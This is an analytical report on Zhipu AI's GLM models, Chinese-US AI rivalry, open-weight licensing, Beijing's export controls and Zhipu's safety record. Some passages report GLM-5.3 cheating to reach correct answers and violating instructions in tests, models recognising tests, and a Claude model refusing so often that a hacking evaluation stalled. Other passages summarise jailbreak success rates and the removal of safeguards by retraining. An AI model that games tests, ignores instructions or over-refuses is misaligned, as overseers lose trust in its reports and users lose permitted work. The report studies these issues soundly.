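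Hacking is the main exception. In July the British and American government AI institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can build a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro may well do better. But much of Mythos's reputation comes from its hacking ability, so Tang's reply, if read as a forecast about Mythos, can't be counted as fulfilled yet.

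Tang's January warning has held up too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which is 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro's. A Chinese laboratory caught up with Anthropic's June model in four and a half months, but by November Anthropic was well ahead again.

Zhipu's own position is uncertain because its newest model, GLM-5.4, is so recent. The company made it available to coding subscribers on 23 November, without benchmark results. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that a member of Zhipu's operations team told users the company had spent three months enlarging the model and scaling up a "Loop Transformer" approach. Looped designs usually pass information through the same layers several times, so that a model can do more computation with the same number of parameters.

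### Zhang's two paths

Zhang told Fang, in Geopolitechs' translation, that China and the US are following different paths, and he doesn't think a ranking of models captures their rivalry. He said the US concentrates capital and effort in a few companies and tries to reach the frontier, going "from zero to one". China can't easily concentrate resources like that, so it cares more about certainty, return on investment and broad access. Its task is to go from one to ten and from ten to a hundred, turning the technology into something useful at each stage, or, as Zhang puts it, "laying eggs along the way". He added that China still can't let itself fall too far behind in innovation.

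DeepSeek is probably the best example of what he means. Tang saw its R1 model as the start of a new paradigm, and Zhipu's bet on coding followed. Zhang is less enthusiastic. He says DeepSeek did not break with existing methods the way GPT had, but cut costs and improved the engineering. DeepSeek showed that a laboratory could get better results without simply adding parameters and data, and gave the technology away. The two views are compatible, since Zhang was talking about the method and Tang about what the industry should do next.

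The two-path account doesn't describe Zhipu very well, though. Zhang's first priority is to lead in base models, and his reason is partly commercial. He told Fang that the leading company can charge a premium while a technology is improving fast, but that everybody competes on price once progress levels off, as it did in face recognition at 97 or 98% accuracy. By his own definitions, that priority is closer to the American path, and so is the Touch High plan, which rules out chasing quick income from applications.

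Zhipu's pricing looks more Chinese, in Zhang's sense. The company charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, compared with $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. But US companies also compete on cost. On version 5 of the index, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within three points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

Zhang also doubts that one company will win soon, though he expects the high cost of base models to reduce the field to a few leading companies. While the technology is young, companies can try different directions and each can find room. The market is also large and growing. He thinks a single company becomes more likely to dominate only when innovation slows, because the leader's advantages then start to compound.

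Tang's hopes for self-training conflict with this. If self-training works, a lead could compound while innovation is speeding up, and the leading company would pull away long before the technology settled down. Zhang might answer that rivals copy each other too quickly for that to happen. The record since June supports that answer so far, although the gap to Fable 5.2 suggests that quick copying doesn't let rivals catch up completely.

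### Blacklist, chips and distillation

US policy mainly affects research capacity. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled US technology. The department said their AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It also said the listing would not substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology of large models.

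Zhipu's growth since then supports the second claim with regard to sales. The company has also found other chips. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as powered by Huawei hardware, and GLM-5.3-Flash also runs on Chinese-made chips. But serving a finished model is easier than training a new one, which needs thousands of chips working in sync for weeks.

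Zhang plays the problem down. He told Fang that the bottleneck in AI keeps moving between algorithms, data and computing power, and that chips became easier to get as Nvidia made more of them. Zhipu, however, can't buy freely from Nvidia. He admitted that Zhipu can't match the big Chinese platforms' spending on computing power, and said that its strength lies in algorithms and research.

OpenAI's complaint about Zhipu concerned adoption. In June 2025 it published an article arguing that Zhipu wanted to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before US or European rivals could get there. A country can lead in adoption with models that are good and cheap, even if they aren't the best. OpenAI's argument is fairly close to Zhang's own account of what China is trying to do, but from a rival's perspective.

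More recently, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in September 2026. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but it is unclear whether they include Zhipu, so the accusation can't be used as evidence about how Zhipu trained GLM.

Whether Moonshot relied on distillation matters for Tang's forecast, because Moonshot is the company that fulfilled it. Distillation can shorten a lag, since the stronger model provides worked examples that would otherwise take much longer to produce. It does less to improve research capacity, because someone else has to build the stronger model first. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5 either way, but if Moonshot relied heavily on distillation, the match is weaker evidence that Chinese research is catching up.

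Chips may now be slowing Zhipu down. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that US limits on advanced computing could delay GLM-5.5, expected that month, until 2027. EconoTimes isn't the strongest source, and GLM-5.4 may be good enough by itself. If it isn't, Musk's guess of the first quarter could still prove right for Zhipu, even though it was too late for China as a whole.

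## What they say the company is for: open models, safety and national purpose

Tang's July 2026 letter sets out a mission as well as a research plan. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang thinks frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not be controlled by a few. Tang believes real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers.

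He doesn't spell out the steps, but the argument seems to need three premises: that it is dangerous in itself for only a few companies or governments to control the best AI, that outsiders can find faults a model's maker would miss, and that open release helps people defending against misuse more than people attempting it.

The concern about concentrated control is reasonable. Cheap access over the internet would also spread the benefits of AI, but publishing the weights makes users more independent, because nobody can cut off someone who has a copy. Zhipu has good reason to care about this because it is on the US Entity List.

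The idea about finding faults comes from open-source software and only partly applies to models. A programmer can read source code, find the mistake and fix it. A model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so outsiders mostly learn about a model by testing it. They can also study its internal computations, which they can't do with a closed model. But if they find a fault, it remains in the copies people have already downloaded.

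When Tang wrote his letter, Zhipu's practice supported his position. The company had released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. GLM-5.3, announced five weeks after the letter, came with a stricter licence of Zhipu's own. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a new clause that requires some companies to pass a Zhipu security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The clause covers companies that sell access to models and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds US$10 billion in any 12 months.

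The clause is odd as a safety measure, because Amazon would need a review but a small host with criminal customers would not. It makes more sense as commercial protection, since Zhipu now earns most of its money by running models for customers and a large cloud company could undercut it. Moonshot and MiniMax have also restricted recent models, while Google and Meta have moved to a standard open licence. Little has changed for most users, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is still under the MIT licence.

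### What Beijing decided

Days before Tang's letter, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) lists Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies at the talks. Tang presumably knew about this, so he may have meant his defence of openness for officials as well as staff.

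The government responded on 16 October with a draft that would put export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft is milder than the July report suggested. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology already made public through open-source releases and academic papers. Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

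The bans are aimed at more sensitive technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds technology for generating or altering malicious code. AI that finds software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned, so exporters would normally need a licence.

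GLM-5.3 is best known for finding vulnerabilities. The draft wouldn't apply to it, because its weights were already public by October. But a successor wouldn't be in the public domain until it was released, and the release itself could count as the export. Zhipu might then need permission to publish its best model, though permission could be easy to get. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the proposed licensing of open-source releases as automatic.

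Registration of certain transfers under the new system became compulsory on the day the draft was published. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, but doesn't mention Zhipu. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules could differ from the draft.

Beijing has thus kept open models legal while giving itself a say over future ones. Online services are exempt, which gives companies another reason to sell access and keep the weights private. A ChinaTalk analyst had predicted in July that Chinese laboratories wouldn't keep their best capabilities open forever. He thought their chief executives sincerely believed in open source but needed money for research.

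### Values inside the model

TechNode translates the fourth goal of the Touch High plan as "extreme safety governance". Tang wants human ethics, social norms and national law written into a model's "value function" instead of added as external patches.

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current situation: V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where s is the situation, E means the expected value, each r is a later reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Researchers influence V indirectly, by choosing the rewards from which the system learns which situations are worth reaching. Tang presumably means that training should reward lawful and ethical conduct until the model behaves that way by itself.

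An external patch might be a filter that blocks requests for malware. An attacker can get round it by describing the malware as something else. Ideally, a model with the right training would still decline, because it would identify what the finished program was for.

Conduct is hard to score because people disagree about what is ethical, and a model can learn to please whoever gives the score. Models don't always follow even simple rules. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 violating instructions in its tests.

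Tang promises heavy spending on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. This would help with the scoring problem. Two models could give the same polite refusal, one because it had learned to avoid harm and the other because it had recognised a test. If researchers could tell the two apart by examining their internal computations, they would know which refusal to trust. Open weights are an advantage because they let researchers outside Zhipu do the same work.

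He also wants superalignment to advance alongside superintelligence. Superalignment means getting AI systems that are more capable than people to act as people intend. Ordinary training relies on people to judge a model's answers, which stops working when people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI popularized the term in 2023, when it set up a superalignment team and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

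"Alongside" also leaves unclear what would happen if capability got ahead, and Tang doesn't say whether Zhipu would then slow down. Zhang didn't either when he repeated the goal in Changsha in November. 王 and colleagues report that he spoke of advancing superintelligence and superalignment together and of writing ethics, laws and regulations into the value function. In their report, he no longer mentioned social norms, and there is nothing about interpretability.

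### What happens after the download

The main objection to Tang's programme is that releasing open models conflicts with making them safe. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so the values Zhipu gives it may not last, and Zhipu can't recall the copies.

Built-in values, which Tang prefers, suit an open model better than filters do. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so someone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring.

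But further training can change a model a great deal. Zhipu says in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's skills and behaviour. Post-training raised its score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4. Another team with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and suitable training exercises could have attempted the same, even if it had no interest in safeguards. Training a model to stop refusing requests usually takes much less work than teaching it a new skill.

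Zhipu calls these abilities "emergent" and writes that they developed faster than it expected. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu must therefore have expected the model to get better at them, even if the speed was a surprise.

Attackers may not need to retrain GLM-5.3 to get past its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones.

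But outsiders with less at stake had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. The non-profit SaferAI reports in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. They allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did, but GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules) than other Chinese open models. CAISI finished those tests three days before Tang's letter.

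Supporters of open models argue, with good reason, that safeguards also block people with legitimate purposes. When agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails kept US frontier models from helping. An organization with its own copy of the weights doesn't have to convince a supplier of its good intentions during an attack. Zhipu says that GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan open-source projects for bugs. It calls this an "open shield".

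KIberblick also doubts that the release helps attackers much, because even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could have paid for access to a commercial model. But this underrates a commercial supplier's ability to block a customer who is caught hacking, which isn't possible when someone runs a downloaded copy.

The strength of the defence depends on timing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the gap between closed and open models as time for people with access to the best closed systems to prepare. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking that AISI had tested, but on narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. Publishing such a model gives attackers little that the best-equipped defenders haven't already had time to study.

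GLM-5.3 got closer to the frontier. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests it completed 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 56. Defenders with early access to Mythos had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Zhipu published a nearly comparable model less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and many organisations take longer than that to install fixes. If Chinese laboratories catch up further, as Tang hopes, defenders will have less time to prepare and his case for immediate openness will weaken.

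### Humanity and the nation

Tang writes that AI must serve "human well-being and national strategies". He doesn't say which comes first, but often it won't matter, because the same work can serve both, as when a cheap model helps a hospital in Hunan.

Security flaws are a harder case because the interests of humanity and the state may conflict. If a GLM model finds a serious flaw in software used worldwide, a quick repair everywhere would be best for human well-being, but a state's security service may prefer to keep the flaw for its own use. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid sharing an undisclosed flaw with foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. Zhipu could therefore report a flaw to the software's developers but couldn't privately warn an exposed foreign hospital. There is no public evidence that Zhipu has held flaws back for the state, and it launched a disclosure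 site in August.

"National law" raises a similar problem, because Tang doesn't say whose law he means. China requires generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", while other countries protect political speech that China forbids, so one set of values can't satisfy both. An online service can apply different rules in different countries, but a downloaded model can't reliably detect which country it's running in. A Chinese company would most likely build Chinese law into the model.

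Foreign users could then retrain the model, as the US search company Perplexity did in 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 so that it would answer political questions the original avoided. Criminals could remove safeguards in the same way that foreign users remove censorship. If Tang lets anyone change the weights, he can't fully guarantee that laws built into the model will stay there.

Zhang talks about national purpose more in terms of supply. He said in Changsha that Zhipu had chosen a fully independent and controllable technical route from the start, and that it now trains and runs its models on very large clusters of Chinese-made chips. He said this is valuable because it makes the technology "trusted" as well as usable. Domestic chips protect Chinese customers from a foreign supply cut-off, but they don't make the model more honest or harder to misuse.

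Customers may care more about what happens to their data. In September, China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) reported that Zhipu would offer a service that keeps neither a customer's inputs nor the model's outputs. Such a service is useful to a bank, but it would leave Zhipu with less to examine if it later suspected a customer of using the model for an attack.

### Promises and deeds

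The fairest way to judge Zhipu's safety work is by a standard the company itself accepted. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to do so. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, to define thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Tang doesn't include this last rule when he talks about superalignment "alongside" superintelligence.

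Zhang also appears to have signed a statement in person at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. It proposed red lines for AI, including one against any system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Full self-training could easily cross that line, though Zhipu's agent in September probably didn't, since engineers still supervised it. It is hard to find a similar statement signed by Tang.

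Under the Seoul commitments, each company was supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025 the research group METR counted twelve companies that had published one, and Zhipu was not among them. Zhipu does not appear to have published a framework with thresholds of this kind since. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the company an F in its safety index in summer 2025 and a D that winter. Several of its competitors also got a D.

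Zhipu's best action on safety was to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Zhipu gave selected security partners early access, published the model's hacking scores and admitted that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release.

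*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Zhipu doesn't seem to have said what result would have led it to withhold the weights. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that the extra two weeks of work on safeguards achieved little.

Zhipu has published capability scores for GLM-5.3. A comparable assessment of biological risk is hard to find, even though SaferAI and CAISI had both raised the subject by July. The company also has no obvious series of interpretability papers to match the spending that Tang promised. He made that promise less than five months ago, so the missing papers matter less than the missing framework, which is almost two years late.
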